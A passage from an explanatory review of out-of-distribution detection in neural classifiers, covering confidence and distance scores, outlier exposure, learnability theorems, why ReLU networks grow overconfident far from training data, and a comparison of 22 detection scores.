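They also tested 14 ImageNet classifiers on all three unfamiliar sets. A confidence threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images also accepted 66.5% of the unfamiliar ones on average. Thresholds on the largest logit, the energy score and the entropy of the probabilities, set the same way, all accepted more than 60%. Individual results varied widely. On ImageNet-OOD, the confidence threshold accepted 77% of images with a ResNet-50 and 56% with the largest version of DINOv2, a network first trained on a huge collection of unlabelled pictures. With the largest logit, DINOv2 accepted 45%.

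The evidence from text is less convincing than it looks. Li and colleagues used BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It was right on 96% of familiar sentence pairs. At the same 95% threshold, it accepted at least 95% of pairs from SNLI, a set derived from image captions. But SNLI has the same three labels as the training data, so a good model should accept and label these pairs. QNLI, which pairs questions with sentences from Wikipedia, is a better test because the task is different. Acceptance rates for QNLI are 83% to 88% in the paper's table but above 92% in its main text.

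### Attempts to repair the scores

Li and colleagues put the distance and probability scores on a common scale and added them together, which should help if the two fail on different inputs. This improved detection on Textures for some networks but gave no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. Combining the scores also can't help with the dogs whose features resemble those of cats, because both scores are computed from the same features.

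Outlier exposure goes further and changes the training. The network also sees a collection of unfamiliar pictures, and the training loss penalises it for favouring any class on them:

loss = (usual loss on familiar pictures) + α × (loss on extra pictures, with an even split as the target)

The constant α sets how much the extra pictures count. This kind of training produced the large gains that Liu, Owens and colleagues reported for the energy score. Li and colleagues tried it on a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 with α at 0.5. Detection improved on most unfamiliar sets but not on MNIST's handwritten digits, probably because the digits look nothing like the extra pictures.

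Training the network to be unsure about a wide range of pictures brought this improvement, but it also made the network less accurate on familiar pictures. Its accuracy on known classes in a new form, such as damaged CIFAR-10 images, fell by more than 10%. *Training-Free Out-Of-Distribution Segmentation With Foundation Models* (2025) notes that in segmentation, where a network labels every part of an image, outlier exposure can similarly bias the network towards detecting anomalies and so make it worse at labelling familiar things. Whether the improvement is worth the lost accuracy depends on whether the user wants known things with a changed appearance to be labelled or flagged.

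Another fix is to add a class for "anything else", but this class covers only inputs similar to the examples used to train it. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class, since they resemble cups, but it failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

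Ensembles and Bayesian methods measure uncertainty about the network itself. They use many sets of weights that fit the training data and treat disagreement between them as a sign that an input is unfamiliar. Li and colleagues object that this disagreement shrinks as familiar data accumulates. With unlimited data, only one set of weights would remain, so there would be no disagreement even on unfamiliar inputs. They confirmed the trend for a Bayesian linear head that classified aeroplanes, dogs and trucks using fixed features. As the training set grew, the head became worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs, and its performance approached that of a single ordinary head.

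This argument is strong for a linear head on fixed features, where enough data determines the weights. It is weaker for ensembles of whole networks, which the experiment didn't test. Familiar data only determines what a network does with familiar inputs, so two deep networks could agree on all of those and still disagree about an unfamiliar one, such as an aeroplane.

### Modelling the familiar data directly

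Li and colleagues argue that using a generative model doesn't by itself solve the problem. Instead of learning to separate classes, such a model estimates p(x), how likely the training source is to produce a given input, and a detector can flag unlikely inputs. They argue that the detector also needs to know how likely the input is under some other source, so that it can compare the two.

In their example, familiar and unfamiliar inputs follow bell curves centred on 0 and 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The correct model of the familiar data gives an AUROC of 0.86. A badly wrong model, centred far below 0, gives 0.92, the best possible, because it ranks larger numbers as more unusual. If the unfamiliar inputs were centred on −2 instead, the correct model would still give 0.86, but the wrong one would give only 0.08. A good model of the familiar data is therefore a much safer choice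 for someone who doesn't know the unfamiliar source, although it isn't the best detector for every source.

How likely a model rates an input also depends on how the model divides up the familiar data. For example, a training set might be half dogs and half cats, with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 of cat. A model that captures how common each breed is will rate a typical dog as 100 times less likely than a typical cat, though both are equally familiar if the goal is to detect other animals.

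Experiments with real images also support this view. Li and colleagues fitted a Gaussian to each ImageNet class's features, as the Mahalanobis method does, then made the fit worse by replacing the measured covariance step by step with a trivial one. Detection of ImageNet-OOD improved at every step. They also tested the Diffusion Transformer, an image generator trained on ImageNet, by adding noise to pictures and measuring how well it removed the noise. It often restored texture pictures accurately despite never having trained on them, so it failed badly as a detector on Textures, though it did reasonably well on iNaturalist.

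### What no method can guarantee

Li and colleagues blame the methods and don't regard the task as fundamentally hard. Other researchers have studied what any method could achieve if it trains only on familiar examples. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) defines detection as learnable if some algorithm's error approaches the lowest available to it as the number of familiar examples grows. The same rate of improvement must hold for every pairing of a familiar and an unfamiliar source under consideration.

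Their simplest negative result concerns overlap. Suppose a detector knows only goldfish, and length is its only measurement. Goldfish are evenly spread between 10 and 20 centimetres. Another kind of fish, absent from the training data, is evenly spread between 15 and 25. A fish of 17 centimetres could be either. The best rule depends on how common the other fish is:

| Share of unfamiliar fish | Errors if the detector accepts fish up to 20 cm | Errors if it accepts fish up to 15 cm |
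|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 45% |
| 90% | 45% | 5% |

The training data contains only goldfish, so it is the same in both cases, and no algorithm can work out from it which rule to use. Fang and colleagues express the requirement as an equation:

lowest R = (1 − α) × lowest R_in + α × lowest R_out

Here α is the share of unfamiliar inputs, and R_in, R_out and R are the error rates on familiar inputs, unfamiliar inputs and all inputs, respectively. Detection is learnable only if the condition above holds for every α. In the example, accepting every fish makes R_in zero and rejecting every fish makes R_out zero, so the right side is always zero, but the left side is 5% when α is 10%.

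AUROC, unlike an error rate, doesn't depend on α, but Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove similar impossibility results for it in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*. In the goldfish example, the AUROC from ranking fish by length depends on how long the other fish is. It is 0.875 if the other fish is between 15 and 25 centimetres long, but 0.125 if it is between 5 and 15.

The 2022 paper also proves that detection can be unlearnable even when no input could come from both sources. The proof assumes that the available rules have limited flexibility, as is usual for neural networks of a fixed size. In ordinary classification, limited flexibility normally makes learning possible. The proof also assumes that there is no limit to how many different inputs a rule can accept, and that for every input, at least one rule rejects it.

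The same paper shows that, for detectors based on softmax confidence or energy with simple fully connected networks, detection is learnable when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap exactly if the number of possible inputs is finite and the network is large enough. The number of possible digital pictures of 224 by 224 pixels is finite, but it has more than 360,000 digits, so the result offers little reassurance in practice.

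### Assumptions that make detection possible

Detectors often work on test sets, which is hard to reconcile with such pessimistic theorems. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) tried to reconcile them by relaxing the definition of learnability. They call detection uniformly learnable if a fixed number of training examples is enough for every pairing of sources, and non-uniformly learnable if the algorithm always succeeds given enough examples, but the number depends on the data.

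The relaxation alone doesn't help when the only assumption is that the sources don't overlap. Any finite training set leaves gaps where unfamiliar inputs could lie, arbitrarily close to familiar ones. Garov and Chaudhuri show that no algorithm can guarantee an expected error below α(1 − α) in every such case, where α is the fraction of inputs that are unfamiliar. If 10% of inputs are unfamiliar, this bound is 9%, compared with a 10% error from accepting every input. Their proof also disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that limited flexibility is enough whenever a perfect rule exists.

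The result changes if every unfamiliar input is more than a known distance τ from every familiar one. The detector can then accept any input within τ of a training example and reject the rest. This rule is nearest-neighbour detection with k = 1 and threshold τ. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it accepts more of the familiar ones as training examples accumulate. Detection is then non-uniformly learnable, and uniformly learnable if the familiar inputs also fit within a region of known size.

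The number of examples needed may still be too large to collect. Covering a region ten times as wide as τ takes on the order of 10 examples with one feature, 100 with two and 10²⁰⁴⁸ with the 2,048 features of a ResNet-50, unless the familiar inputs occupy only a tiny part of the feature space.

Detection can also be learnable without a minimum gap if one of the two sources has a sufficiently smooth density and the designer knows how smooth it is. If goldfish lengths taper off towards 20 centimetres instead of stopping abruptly, few goldfish are close to the border with longer fish, so a detector can reject fish near that border while wrongly rejecting few goldfish. This is one of the few encouraging theoretical results for near-OOD detection. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that real data may have properties of this kind, but they don't test this.

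The assumptions must also hold for the features, since the detector receives only those. The network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks left no gap between the features of dogs and those of cats, even though the pictures differed.

### Whether broad pretraining supplies the missing features

The most promising reply to Li and colleagues is to take the features from a network trained on much more than the classes of interest. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this with DINOv2 in *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, using ImageNet as the familiar data. They left the network's weights unchanged and used k-NN distance as the score. This method accepted as familiar an average of 29.3% of unfamiliar images from iNaturalist, Textures and two sets of scenes, compared with the 54.7% that Sun and colleagues reported for a ResNet-50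 trained only on ImageNet.

When Zhao and colleagues trained DINOv2 further on ImageNet, detection got worse on three of the four sets. This fits Li and colleagues' argument that training on the familiar classes can remove features that would have revealed unfamiliar ones.

*Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for why a classifier's features may not reveal unfamiliar inputs when its training data all comes from one domain, such as X-rays. If every training image is an X-ray, recognizing an image as an X-ray doesn't help the classifier choose between diseases. The paper proves that if a network keeps only the information it needs to predict its labels, it retains nothing about the domain. The proof assumes that the features identifying the domain are statistically independent of those identifying the class.

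Real networks don't discard nearly that much information. Yang and colleagues took a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet and trained it further on single-domain data. Its FPR95 on pictures from outside the domain was 38.9%. A detector with no useful information would have an FPR95 of 95%, so the network kept much of the information needed to detect unfamiliar pictures. The result is still poor for such an easy task. One set of medical classifiers had an FPR95 of 53% on handwritten digits, even though digits look nothing like medical images.

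Unmodified DINOv2 features almost solved the problem of detecting inputs from outside the domain, with an FPR95 of 0.9%. But on new classes within the domain, such as a disease missing from the training data, the FPR95 was 79.7%, worse than the 61.8% for the ResNet-50 with further training. Broad pretraining had supplied the features that identify an X-ray, but not those that separate diseases. Yang and colleagues therefore use two detectors in sequence. The first measures k-NN distance in DINOv2's features and rejects pictures from outside the domain. The second uses the classifier's own features to look for new classes among the rest, so it can still miss a new class that those features don't separate from the known ones.

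Li and colleagues also tested the effect of scale. Even with the largest DINOv2, the oracle's error on ImageNet-OOD was over 5%, so the features lack some of what a detector needs, but they contain most of it. The best of the six ordinary scores did much worse than the oracle, and using unfamiliar images to choose the right directions recovered much of the difference. For networks this large, missing features seem to be a smaller problem than not knowing which features to use. The claim that a classifier's features can't reveal unfamiliar inputs is therefore too strong for these large networks, although it describes the three-class network well.

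Interpreting results from pretrained networks also requires knowing what the pretraining data contained. Li and colleagues compared 54 networks and found that some of those pretrained on ImageNet-21K before training on ImageNet were much better at detecting ImageNet-OOD images. Those images come from ImageNet-21K, so the networks had already trained on the supposedly unfamiliar classes. Such pretraining may be a good way to build a detector, but these results provide little evidence about detecting classes that are also new to the pretraining.

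### What an imperfect score is good for

The scores can be useful even if most of this criticism is right. In the earlier example of 10,000 pictures, the detector wrongly rejected 495 familiar ones. If the 100 unfamiliar pictures resembled ImageNet-OOD and the detector used DINOv2's largest logit, it would also flag about 55 of those, for a total of about 550. A person who checked 550 pictures at random would find only five or six unfamiliar ones on average. Checking the flagged pictures would therefore find about ten times as many, even if the scores measure something slightly different from what the person wants to know.

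*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) also reports that, for networks trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC of several detectors remained high across different kinds of unfamiliar input. The detectors' scores were much worse at indicating which kind an input was, because the scores for different kinds overlapped heavily. A system can therefore use a high score to flag a picture for a person to check, but not to identify what is wrong with it.

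An average gain is less useful to someone who needs protection from a particular kind of input. The ImageNet networks that detected many other textures performed close to chance on stripes, which their overall scores did not reveal. Fang and colleagues conclude from their theorems that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere, and that different situations need different designs. A hospital can collect scans of the wrong body part to test its detector, but it cannot run a similar test for a disease that nobody has described yet.

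## Whether confidence rises or falls away from the training data

A common kind of network provably becomes almost certain of some label when an input is scaled up far enough. In most experiments, though, confidence drops as inputs become less familiar. Both findings are well supported. They are compatible because "far from the training data" means something different in each, and because confidence depends heavily on the length of the feature vector, which can grow or shrink for unfamiliar inputs.

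### Why confidence can rise

Suppose the toy network computes the feature vector (20, 10) for an input. The vector is 20.6 units from A's mean and 21.5 from B's, while the two means are only 2.8 units apart, so the input doesn't resemble either class. But the logits are 40 for A and 20 for B, so softmax gives A a probability of about 99.9999998%.

The vector (2, 1) points in the same direction as (20, 10) but gives A only 88%. Making it ten times as long multiplies both logits by ten, which widens the gap between them from 2 to 20. The vector (10, 9) is also far from both class means, but it still gets 88% because it lies close to the decision boundary, so distance from the means isn't enough by itself to raise confidence. Scaling up a feature vector moves it farther from the boundary unless it starts exactly on the boundary.

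Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that the same thing happens when the input itself is scaled up. For almost any input x and any confidence below 100%, there is a factor α large enough that the network labels αx with at least that confidence. The proof has three steps:

1. The on-off patterns of the ReLUs divide the space of inputs into a finite number of regions. Within each region, the logit of class k is a linear function, vₖ · x + aₖ.
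2. Each region is convex, which means that a straight line between two of its points never leaves it. A ray from the origin therefore can't leave a region and come back. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray eventually enters one and stays there.
3. In that last region, the gap between the logits of classes k and j is α(vₖ − vⱼ) · x + (aₖ − aⱼ). If k is the class with the largest vₖ · x, its lead over every other class grows without limit as α grows, and its probability approaches 100%.

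The theorem requires that no two classes have the same v in any region, because the gap between two classes with the same v would stay constant there. Hein and colleagues don't prove that trained networks meet this condition, but they find it hard to imagine a normally trained one that doesn't. "Almost any" excludes directions in which two classes tie exactly. The theorem covers convolutional layers, residual connections, pooling and batch normalisation, which ResNet-50 uses and which becomes a fixed scaling and shift once training ends.

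Temperature scaling can't fix this overconfidence. A temperature of 10 lowers the toy network's confidence at (20, 10) to 88%, but at (200, 100) the network is as confident as before. Any fixed temperature only moves the overconfidence further from the training data. Declining to answer when confidence is low doesn't help either, because the network's confidence on these inputs is high.

### A classifier that becomes unsure far away

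Not every classifier behaves like this. Radial-basis networks, an older design, compute logits from terms that fade with distance from the training examples:

zₖ = Σᵢ cₖᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²)

Here xᵢ is a training example, cₖᵢ is its learned weight for class k, and γ sets how quickly its influence fades. Far from all the examples, every logit is close to zero, so softmax gives each of the C classes a probability of about 1/C. Hein and colleagues proved that every probability is within ε of 1/C if the distance r to the nearest training example satisfies

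r² ≥ (1/γ) × log(S / log(1 + Cε))

S is the largest sum of absolute differences between any two classes' weights. For example, with two classes, γ = 1, S = 10 and ε = 0.01, the required distance is about 2.5. Any input further than that from every training example gets a probability between 49% and 51% for each class.

This guarantee is less useful for photographs. A new picture of a goldfish can differ from every training picture in most of its pixels, so a radial-basis network that compares pixels could give it low confidence too. Distance-aware networks such as DUQ compare feature vectors instead, which makes them vulnerable to feature collapse. Hein and colleagues describe obtaining a similar guarantee for neural networks as an important open problem.

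### Training a network to be unsure about noise

Hein and colleagues also tried to reduce the problem through training, using a method they call CEDA. They filled half of each training batch with ordinary images and half with noise, and penalised the network for high confidence on the noise. To make the noise, they shuffled the pixels of training images or drew pixel values at random, then blurred the result.

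A stronger version, ACET, searches near each noise image for the image that gets the highest confidence, changing each pixel value by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. It then penalises the network's confidence on that image. The table shows the average confidence of networks trained on CIFAR-10, where the lowest possible confidence is 10%.

| Test images | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
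| CIFAR-10 (familiar) | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-100 (other objects) | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |
| Photographs of classrooms | 73.8% | 73.5% | 74.5% |
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100.0% | 98.5% | 11.2% |

ACET solved the problem for noise and greatly reduced it for house numbers, without making the network less accurate on familiar images. It made almost no difference for the classrooms or the new kinds of object. This suggests that training can lower a network's confidence on noise without lowering it on ordinary photographs of unfamiliar things.

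The theorem still applies to a network trained with ACET. Hein and colleagues took 10,000 images of random noise and measured how much they had to scale up each one before the network reached 99.9% confidence. For CIFAR-10, the median factor was 8.1 with ordinary training and 45.3 with ACET. For CIFAR-100, it was 9.9 with either method.

The table also contains evidence that confidence falls away from the training data. With ordinary training, average confidence was 94.9% on familiar images and between 74% and 83% on every set of unfamiliar images that had not been altered to raise it. The network was still badly overconfident about these unfamiliar images.

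### Why confidence usually falls

*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) argues that this fall in confidence is part of a general pattern. As inputs become less familiar, a network's predictions tend to move towards the best constant guess, which is the single output that would give the lowest training loss if the network used it for every input. For a classifier, this guess gives each class a probability equal to its share of the training labels, so ten equally common classes would get 10% each.

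The experiments used networks trained on eight datasets. The unfamiliar inputs included damaged CIFAR-10 pictures, drawings of ImageNet classes, skin lesions from patients in other countries and product reviews by other customers. The unfamiliarity of each test set was measured by training a simple model to tell its inputs from the training data, then averaging the probability the model gave that each test input came from the test set. An average of 0.5 means the model couldn't tell the two apart, and 1 means it always could.

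They then measured how far the classifier's predictions were from the best constant guess, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σⱼ pⱼ log(pⱼ / qⱼ)

Here pⱼ is the predicted probability of class j and qⱼ is that class's share of the training labels. If the toy network's two classes are equally common, the divergence is 0.33 for a prediction of 88% for A, 0.02 for 60%, and zero for 50%.

Predictions were generally closer to the best constant guess on test sets that were easier to tell from the training data. This was also true of networks that predict a number together with a margin of uncertainty. Their margins grew, so the pattern can't be explained only by all outputs becoming smaller.

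This is good evidence about averages over whole test sets, but an individual unfamiliar input can still get high confidence. The measure of unfamiliarity can also rate familiar data as unfamiliar. If a test set contained only one common kind of training picture, the simple model could distinguish it from the full training set, even though the classifier would label it well.

The evidence from text is weaker. To increase the shift, Kang and colleagues kept only the unfamiliar product reviews that the classifier had labelled wrongly. Classifiers tend to be less confident about their errors even on familiar data, so some of the fall in confidence may come from this selection.

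### Shorter feature vectors

Kang and colleagues trace the fall to the later layers of the network, where the weights respond mainly to a few directions in which the features of training inputs vary. Features of unfamiliar inputs fit these directions less well, so less of their signal passes through each layer. The feature vector becomes shorter, and the constants that the network adds at each layer have more influence on the output. When the researchers set the features at a late layer to zero, the constants alone produced an output close to the best constant guess.

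In the toy network, the constants are zero, so an input with no features gets 50% for each class. Shrinking (1.5, 0.5) to a tenth of its length gives (0.15, 0.05), and A's probability falls from 88% to 55%. The same calculation produces both this low confidence and the near-100% confidence at (20, 10).

Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, make this relationship explicit by writing each logit, without its constant, as

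zⱼ = ‖wⱼ‖ × ‖h‖ × cos θⱼ

Here θⱼ is the angle between the feature vector h and the weight vector of class j. Halving the length of h has the same effect on softmax as a temperature of 2. Unlike an ordinary temperature, the length of h varies from input to input. Confidence can also fall when the length stays the same, if h points in a direction that matches no class well.

Pearce and colleagues explain the shorter vectors by treating a deep network as a filter. Each layer responds strongly to patterns that help separate the training classes, and an unfamiliar image usually contains fewer of these patterns or combines them in unusual ways. To test this, they trained a network on handwritten digits reduced to 9 by 9 black or white pixels, then gave it more than 100 million random images. The images that got the highest confidence looked like noisy digits.

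The arrangement of the classes also affects whether confidence falls on unfamiliar inputs. Pearce and colleagues trained networks on three kinds of digit, either fixing the last layer's weight vectors in different arrangements or letting the network learn them. All the networks labelled about 99.5% of familiar digits correctly. Confidence distinguished pictures of clothing from digits well only when the weight vectors were learned or were evenly spread, as in neural collapse. An even spread leaves more room between the classes, where confidence is low.

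### The familiarity hypothesis

Some detectors treat an input as unfamiliar when its largest logit is low. In *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, Dietterich and Guyer (2022) argue that these detectors respond mainly to the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. They trained a network on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and counted how many features had a value above 1 for each picture. The average was about 10 for pictures of the familiar classes and 6 for pictures of the other four.

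Dietterich and Guyer then tested whether the missing features described the object or its background. They trained a classifier on eight kinds of object, such as birds and trains, and blurred the object in each photograph but not the background. If blurring lowered a feature's value, the feature responded to the presence of something in the object. Next, they gave the classifier photographs of seven other kinds of object and compared each feature's contribution to the largest logit with its usual contribution for that class.

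The largest logit fell by about 7.5 points in the photograph where it was lowest. Features that respond to the presence of a familiar object and normally raise the logit accounted for 6.2 of those points. Across all 857 unfamiliar photographs, these features explained nearly all the variation in the detector's scores for how unfamiliar each image was. In the photographs scored as most familiar, they raised the logit above its usual level.

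Dietterich and Guyer predicted that, if the hypothesis is right, a detector of this kind should make two kinds of error. It may reject a goldfish that is half hidden behind a plant, because many of the usual features are missing. It may also accept a photograph of a goldfish next to an unknown animal, because the goldfish supplies the familiar features.

The hypothesis concerns classes the network never learned, while Kang and colleagues studied known classes in new forms. Feature vectors are shorter in both cases, which suggests a common mechanism but doesn't show that every unfamiliar input has a shorter feature vector.

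### Exceptions to the fall

Kang and colleagues found two exceptions in their own experiments. When they altered pictures of digits to mislead a classifier, its predictions were further from the best constant guess than on unaltered digits, and the feature vectors were longer. The other exception was a network that estimates age from photos of faces. Blurring the faces moved its predictions towards the constant guess, but adding noise (scattered bright and dark pixels) moved them away from it. The researchers suspect that the network treats rough texture as wrinkles, because it predicted higher ages as they added more noise.

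The exception with the faces occurred without anyone trying to fool the network. Noise that happens to resemble a useful feature can strengthen the signal. So whether confidence falls depends on both how different the input is and which features the network has learned to detect.

Pearce and colleagues estimated how often the two kinds of failure occur. They trained ResNet-18 networks on each of five image collections, using the other four as unfamiliar data. A score based on the spread of the softmax probabilities had an average AUROC of 0.884, compared with 0.926 for a detector that estimated the density of training features.

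They attribute this difference of 4.2 percentage points mainly to unfamiliar inputs whose features are far from the training features but get high confidence, as (20, 10) does. They attribute the remaining 7.4 points to unfamiliar inputs whose features overlap with those of familiar ones. The split is approximate because the 4.2 points also include the effect of familiar inputs with unclear labels, and errors in the density estimate would inflate the 7.4. Still, in these tests the kind of failure that Hein and colleagues' theorem describes seems to matter less than overlapping features.

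### How far the two findings can be reconciled

The two sets of results are mathematically compatible. Kang and colleagues' theoretical analysis assumes that inputs have a length of at most 1, while Hein and colleagues' theorem needs inputs that can grow without limit. Pixel values have a maximum, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to valid images, as Hein and colleagues acknowledge. Pearce and colleagues add that scaling up an input is a poor model of an unfamiliar photograph, even though it is the obvious way to create an outlier on a two-dimensional graph.

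Limiting pixel values to the valid range doesn't remove the danger, though. Hein and colleagues clipped the values of their scaled-up noise images to that range. At the median scaling factor for CIFAR-10, 8.1, this would set about 88% of the colour values to the maximum, leaving a mostly white picture with random specks. With ordinary training, the CIFAR-10 network gave 99.9% of the clipped images a confidence above 95%. Training with ACET reduced that share to 3.4%. For networks trained on SVHN, ACET reduced it only from 99.9% to 50.2%.

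In Hein and colleagues' table, confidence was lower on average for the unfamiliar photographs and noise, but some simple, valid images still got very high confidence. Low average confidence on photographs of other objects is therefore little assurance that confidence will also be low when a faulty camera produces mostly white pictures.

Another possible safeguard is layer normalisation, which most transformers use and which recalculates the scale for every input. Batch normalisation doesn't provide this safeguard, because its scale is fixed after training. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, studied infinitely wide, fully connected networks trained to predict a number. They proved that one layer normalisation anywhere in such a network keeps its expected output within a limit, however extreme the input. Without it, some training sets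 lead to outputs that grow indefinitely.

Ziomek and colleagues found the same contrast in small, finite networks fitted to simple curves. Outside the training range, the ordinary network's output continued along a straight line, while the outputs of the networks with layer normalisation soon levelled off. The guarantee depends on how training chooses the weights, because other weights could fit the same training data perfectly and still produce outputs of unlimited size, even with layer normalisation.

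In a transformer, whether outputs stay bounded also depends on where normalisation is applied. Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025), in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, point out that residual connections can carry large values around the normalisation inside each block. They prove that outputs stay bounded if the model also normalises just before the last layer, as is standard.

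A classifier can still be confident when its outputs are limited. Suppose the toy network rescales every feature vector to a length of 2 before computing the logits. The vector (20, 10) becomes about (1.8, 0.9), and A's probability drops from almost 100% to 86%. But (20, 0) becomes (2, 0), which is A's class mean, and A's probability is 98%. Rescaling also lengthens short vectors, so A's probability for (0.2, 0.1), which contains very little of either pattern, rises from 55% to 86%. This normalisation prevents the runaway confidence in Hein and colleagues' theorem, but it can also remove the short length that would have served as a warning.

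Layer normalisation may make transformers depend more on the direction of the feature vector than on its length. Some information about length can survive, since layer normalisation usually includes a learned scale for each feature, and Müller and Hein found that lengths varied considerably in some vision transformers. Kang and colleagues found that features still shrank in small image networks with layer normalisation, although these weren't transformers.

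### Evidence from transformers

Direct tests on transformers are limited. Naim and colleagues trained transformers to infer a mathematical function from a few examples and predict its next value. For straight lines, the mean squared error was about 0.00001 when the coefficients came from the training range and 0.62 when the range was three times as wide. As inputs moved further outside the training range, the predictions levelled off at fixed limits. Training a transformer without the final normalisation removed these limits, but its error still rose sharply. The networks predicted numbers instead of classes, so the experiment doesn't show what happens to softmax confidence.

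Results for image classifiers are mixed. In Li and colleagues' tests, a confidence threshold caught more unfamiliar images with the largest DINOv2 vision transformer than with a ResNet-50, but even with DINOv2 it missed more than half of them.

*TOOD* (2026) reports a less encouraging result for a vision transformer that learned the CIFAR-10 classes in five stages, using a method called iCaRL. The energy score had an average AUROC of 0.545, close to guessing, and a correction for differences between the stages raised it only to 0.580. These numbers are weak evidence about ordinary transformers, because they come from a single training run and learning classes in stages can itself distort the logits.

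There is also little evidence on whether training remedies work for transformers. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (2025) notes that none of the training-based methods in the OpenOOD benchmark had used a vision transformer. ACET's success on LeNet and ResNet networks may not carry over to transformers.

### Inputs that remain dangerous

Hein and colleagues' theorem applies most clearly to numerical inputs without a fixed range. For example, someone could enter a blood measurement in the wrong unit and give a medical classifier a value 1,000 times too large. If the network uses ReLU and nothing limits its inputs, the mistake may increase its confidence in its diagnosis. The same problem can occur with images if a program doesn't rescale them, because a network that expects pixel values between 0 and 1 then receives values up to 255 times too large.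 Checking the range of every input before it reaches the network would catch both errors.

A range check doesn't catch valid images that someone has altered on purpose. *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks* (Enevoldsen, Gundersen and colleagues, 2023) reports that, in a test on one dataset and one type of network, small deliberate changes could almost completely reverse the ranking, making new classes appear more familiar than known ones.

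New classes that closely resemble the training classes are harder to guard against, because their pictures aren't extreme in any way. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) uses the term "familiarity trap" for a classifier's tendency to mistake such classes for known ones with high confidence. A picture of a fish from outside the training classes may contain most of the features of a goldfish, which gives it a long feature vector close to the goldfish mean. Neither training on noise nor normalising the features will help with this picture.

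## Whether distance scores outperform class probabilities in tests

Class probabilities work best for catching a classifier's ordinary mistakes on familiar pictures. On unfamiliar pictures, scores that use distances or other properties of the feature vector often do better, but which score does best depends on the network, its training and the kind of picture. Comparisons that rank the scores differently usually tested them on different networks or with different settings, and some older test sets of unfamiliar pictures included familiar ones by mistake.

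### A comparison of 22 scores

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tested 22 scores, half computed from logits or probabilities and half from feature vectors. They trained VGG-13, a 13-layer convolutional network that processes images with sliding filters, and fine-tuned a vision transformer already trained on other images. The familiar images came from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, CIFAR-100 regrouped into 20 broader classes, and TinyImageNet. The unfamiliar images came from SVHN, Textures, Places and three other sets of scenes.

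For each familiar dataset, they used CLIP to measure the distance to every unfamiliar dataset in four ways, and a clustering program sorted the unfamiliar datasets into near, mid and far. "Near" therefore doesn't mean quite the same here as in OpenOOD. Three versions of CLIP gave largely the same order.

Their main measure, AUGRC, is the share of all inputs that a detector accepts and gets wrong, averaged as the threshold loosens and it accepts more inputs. Suppose a score ranks five pictures from most to least familiar, and one is actually unfamiliar. If that picture comes last, the share is zero until the detector accepts all five, when it rises to 20%, so the average is 4%. If it comes first, the share is 20% throughout. In the tests on unfamiliar pictures, the researchers left out familiar pictures that the network had mislabelled, so catching ordinary errors did not improve a score's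 result. On a fixed set of pictures, AUGRC then ranks the scores in the same order as AUROC.

To find out which differences were reliable, they ranked the scores within each test and checked whether the average ranks differed by more than chance would produce. They then compared the scores in pairs. The top group consists of the best score and those that the tests couldn't distinguish from it or from one another. These scores appeared most often in the top groups:

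| Task | VGG-13 | Fine-tuned vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Catching ordinary errors | confidence, GEN | confidence, GEN |
| Near OOD | energy, largest logit | no consistent winner |
| Mid OOD | CTM, fDBD, energy | reconstruction error |
| Far OOD | CTM, fDBD, NNGuide | residual score, ViM, pNML |

GEN is a form of entropy computed from the largest class probabilities. CTM compares the direction of a feature vector with that of a class mean, and fDBD measures the vector's distance to the decision boundaries. NNGuide multiplies the energy score by the input's similarity to nearby training examples. Reconstruction and residual scores measure how much of a feature vector lies outside the main directions in which training features vary. ViM combines that amount with the logits. pNML estimates how easily the last layer could learn to give the input any label.

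On VGG-13, scores computed from the logits (margin scores) worked best on near-OOD pictures, the out-of-distribution pictures most like the training data. Scores based on feature geometry became more competitive as the pictures became less familiar, so measuring distance helped least on the pictures that are hardest to detect. Energy, a logit-based score, was also in many of the top groups for mid-OOD pictures.

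The Mahalanobis score did poorly in this comparison. Normalising the length of the feature vectors improved it in 93% of the tests on VGG-13 and 61% of those on the transformer. Keeping only the main directions of the training features improved it in 50 of 64 comparisons on VGG-13. With either change, it still rarely reached a top group. The 22 scores compared don't include plain k-NN distance.

The results also depended on how the unfamiliar datasets were grouped. For the transformer trained on CIFAR-100, splitting them into near and far left eight scores tied for the lead in the far group. With three groups, one reconstruction score led at mid distance and two others at far distance. The pairwise tests also didn't correct for the large number of comparisons. A correction would not remove any score from a top group but may add others, so the table is stronger evidence that the scores in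 a top group are competitive than that the rest are not.

### How training changes the ranking

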